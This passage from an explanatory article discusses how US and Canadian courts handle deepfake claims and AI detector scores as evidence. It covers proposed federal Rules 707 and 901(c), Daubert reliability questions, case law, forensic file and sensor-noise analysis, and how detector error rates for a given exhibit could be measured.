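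In federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether a video is authentic enough for a jury to see. The party offering the video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who saw the event is usually enough. If the video comes from a security camera that nobody was watching, the party can show that the recording system produces accurate results. Because the standard is low, a detector's flag will seldom keep genuine footage out of a trial, but the other side can still try to use the flag to persuade the jury that the footage is fake.

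The detector's result has to meet a stricter test if an expert presents it. Rule 702 requires the party to show that, more likely than not, the expert's testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Federal judges also use questions from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether other specialists have reviewed it and generally accept it, and whether the examiner followed standard procedures. This summary of the questions is by Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, who studies evidence law, and is quoted in a memo by the law professor Daniel Capra in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) agenda book for May.

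A known error rate is not enough if it covers only genuine videos. AIGVDet wrongly flagged only 2.5% of genuine videos, but it flagged an even smaller share of the fakes. A judge needs both rates, measured at the threshold the examiner used and on footage like the exhibit.

### Two proposed rules, neither in force

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but its role is less clear when a paralegal uploads a video to a detection website and offers the printout as evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert.

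Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts already face the problem, especially in criminal cases. According to the law firm Proskauer, the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence and the proposal addressed a speculative need.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, and decided not to publish it for comment yet. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case and whether independent evaluators have tested it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, validation studies showing a low error rate may compensate. Most video detectors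 would have difficulty meeting this standard for a reposted phone clip, because detectors in published tests on such clips had high error rates or caught few fakes.

The committee's other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with alleged deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. If the party did so, the side offering the exhibit would have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because the witness can mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

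False positives matter most in the first of those steps. The draft does not specify whether a detector's flag would be enough. Using the worked figures, a video flagged by D3 is still 84% likely to be genuine, so that flag should not be enough without other evidence. A WaveRep flag would make the video slightly more likely to be synthetic than genuine, provided WaveRep's benchmark rates applied to the exhibit.

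Genuine reposted footage could be challenged in court even without a detector. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that Capra has suggested a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, unexplained compression artifacts and the absence of the original file. All three are normal in a genuine clip saved from WhatsApp. If 95% of fakes and 90% of genuine reposts lack camera metadata, for example, its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and is almost no evidence of fakery. A judge who treated missing metadata as a reason for an inquiry would put the burden of proof on people with genuine footage who have lost the phone that filmed it.

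Neither rule is in force as of December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from a panel of specialists on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

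One reason for waiting is that few judges have faced the problem. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had seen a party challenge a recording as a deepfake, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Of the 914 who had not, 82% would require some initial evidence before looking into such a claim. Among those who described what they would want, 42% would accept fairly minimal evidence, such as an affidavit or a technical sign of inauthenticity, and only 3% would insist on an expert. A detector printout could be enough for the 42% unless judges ask for the detector's error rates.

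### Challenges to genuine video

Courts have usually rejected unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told a federal jury in New York, with no basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The court set aside the judgment the defendant had won. The committee's draft note on Rule 901(c) cites this case to show that judges can already control such arguments. It also cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message unless the demonstration was linked to the messages in the case.

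The argument can also come from a well-funded defendant. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were authentic, since he was a frequent target of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the recordings. This approach requires no analysis of the recordings, but a court can use it only when the speaker is alive and within its reach.

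Canadian judges have taken much the same approach. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance for judges that uses the case as an example. The guidance, which creates no new law, advises judges to decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, rather than accept them merely because the technology exists or dismiss them without consideration. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province is also drafting formal rules for civil cases on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

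Rulings on technical evidence of fakery are harder to find. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik*, a New York case in the judicial survey, the parties disputed whether AI had generated or manipulated some recordings. The judge refused the expert report because it was submitted too late, so the court never decided whether the report's methods worked.

*State v. Puloka* (2024), in Washington State, is the best-known ruling on AI and video, though it concerned enhancement rather than detection. The defendant, charged with murder after a shooting outside a bar, wanted to show jurors phone footage that an expert had sharpened with the commercial program Topaz Video AI. A forensic video analyst for the prosecution testified that the program had added and removed detail. The judge excluded the enhanced version because the method lacked general acceptance among forensic video analysts, the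 test Washington courts use instead of *Daubert*. Capra's memo cites the case as an example of a court excluding an AI tool that was not made for forensic use.

The same objection applies when a party runs a detector trained on clean studio clips on a dark, reposted clip. *Puloka* also gives owners of genuine footage a reason to keep the original, because a detector could flag an enhanced copy for containing pixels that software computed.

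### What examiners use instead of a score

A forensic examiner who has the original file can often examine its structure instead of judging the picture. An MP4 or MOV file consists of nested blocks, known as boxes or atoms, which hold the compressed frames, an index to them and descriptive text. The software that writes the file determines the order of many blocks and much of the optional text, so an iPhone, an Android phone and an editing program produce recognisably different files. The examiner films test clips with the same phone model and software version and compares their structure with the exhibit's. Grain, motion blur and noise reduction don't affect the comparison.

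This method has false positives too, because trimming a clip or sending it through a messaging app can rewrite the file's structure without changing what the footage shows. A match isn't conclusive either, because a skilled forger could imitate the structure. Liu and colleagues gave the video tracks in all their test clips the same name, which shows how easily software can change such fields.

If the examiner has the phone, its sensor's fixed noise pattern gives a more specific test, provided the exhibit has enough frames to average out the random noise. Averaging *n* frames divides the random noise by $\sqrt{n}$. If the pattern has a strength of 1 and the random noise a strength of 20, averaging 900 frames, or 30 seconds of video, reduces the noise to about 0.67, and the pattern stands out. If compression halves the pattern's strength, the examiner needs four times as many frames, or two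 minutes of video, for the same contrast. Block patterns from the encoder make the sensor pattern harder to detect because they don't average out as random noise does.

A match with test recordings from the phone is strong evidence that it filmed the exhibit. A failure to match is much weaker evidence that it did not, because stabilisation and noise reduction can hide the phone's pattern in a genuine clip.

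The phone may also hold evidence outside the video, such as other clips from the same minute, a thumbnail, a cloud backup or location records. Witnesses can confirm what happened and who was filming. The chain of custody, a log of everyone who has held the file, shows whether anyone had a chance to alter it. Examiners compute a hash when they receive the evidence so they can later prove their copy is unchanged.

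Most of this disappears if only a reposted copy survives:

| Evidence | What remains in a reposted copy |
|---|---|
| File structure | Traces of the platform's software, which has replaced the camera's structure |
| Metadata | Usually no camera data, though the platform may have a record of the upload |
| Compression history | Signs of repeated encoding, which genuine reposts share with edited clips |
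| Sensor noise pattern | A weakened pattern, often too faint or distorted to match after resizing and compression |
| The device | Nothing, unless investigators find the person who filmed |
| Witnesses | Their full value, if anyone can identify them |
| Chain of custody | A record that starts when the investigator downloaded the clip |

Compression has the least effect on authentication by witnesses and other recordings of the event, but draft Rule 901(c) would give an eyewitness's word less weight once someone had raised a plausible challenge to the video's authenticity. A genuine reposted video of an event that nobody else filmed would then be very hard to defend.

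### Whether courts should hear the score

The case for admitting detector scores is that jurors will form an opinion about a disputed video even without them. In experiments, ordinary viewers' likelihood ratios were mostly around 2, far below WaveRep's 14. Courts also admit other imperfect evidence, provided the other side can question the expert about its errors. A lawyer can do this when a score comes with a true positive rate, a false positive rate and a description of the test clips.

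Excluding detector scores could also lead courts to admit fakes. In a Texas case, a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination caught it. But nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so we can't assume that a detector would have helped.

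Opponents of admitting detector scores can argue that nobody knows the error rate for a particular exhibit. The ACLU, quoted in Capra's memo, argues that even an accurate technology may fail in a particular instance, and that manufacturers have every incentive to overstate how well their tools work. A commercial detector may also have changed between the vendor's test and the trial, and a lawyer can't cross-examine software. Not all specialists expect the tools to improve. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee in October that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future, Brinsa reports.

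Jurors might also mistake a detector's score for the probability that the video is fake. Grossman told Thomson Reuters that overdoing warnings could make jurors question "even legitimate evidence", which would make it easier for litigants to dismiss genuine video as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

The objections to using detector scores are much stronger for jurors than for judges. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article about national security cases, proposes a hearing well before trial, after which the judge would weigh the video's value as evidence against the danger of unfair prejudice. Judges deciding whether to admit evidence can generally consider material that a jury could not see. A judge could use a score as one reason to look harder for the original file or other witnesses, and keep the score from the jury unless the expert could justify the detector's error rates for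 that kind of footage.

An examiner can sometimes measure error rates that fit the case. If the parties agree that the exhibit came from a particular phone model and went through WhatsApp once, the examiner can film several hundred separate clips with that model in similar light, send them through WhatsApp and score them. If the detector flags 6 of 300, its false positive rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. The examiner then does the same with fakes from generators that a forger could plausibly have used. If the detector catches 40% of them, the likelihood ratio for a flag is about 20, with a range of about 9 to 44 from uncertainty in the false positive rate alone.

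Testing a detector on genuine clips recorded and shared in the same way as the exhibit takes a few days of work and requires no access to the detector's code. But the examiner has to know how the exhibit was recorded and shared. With an anonymous clip that has passed through several platforms, the examiner doesn't know which phone to use, which apps to send the test clips through or how many times. Courts are especially likely to want a detector result for such clips, because there is little other evidence about them.
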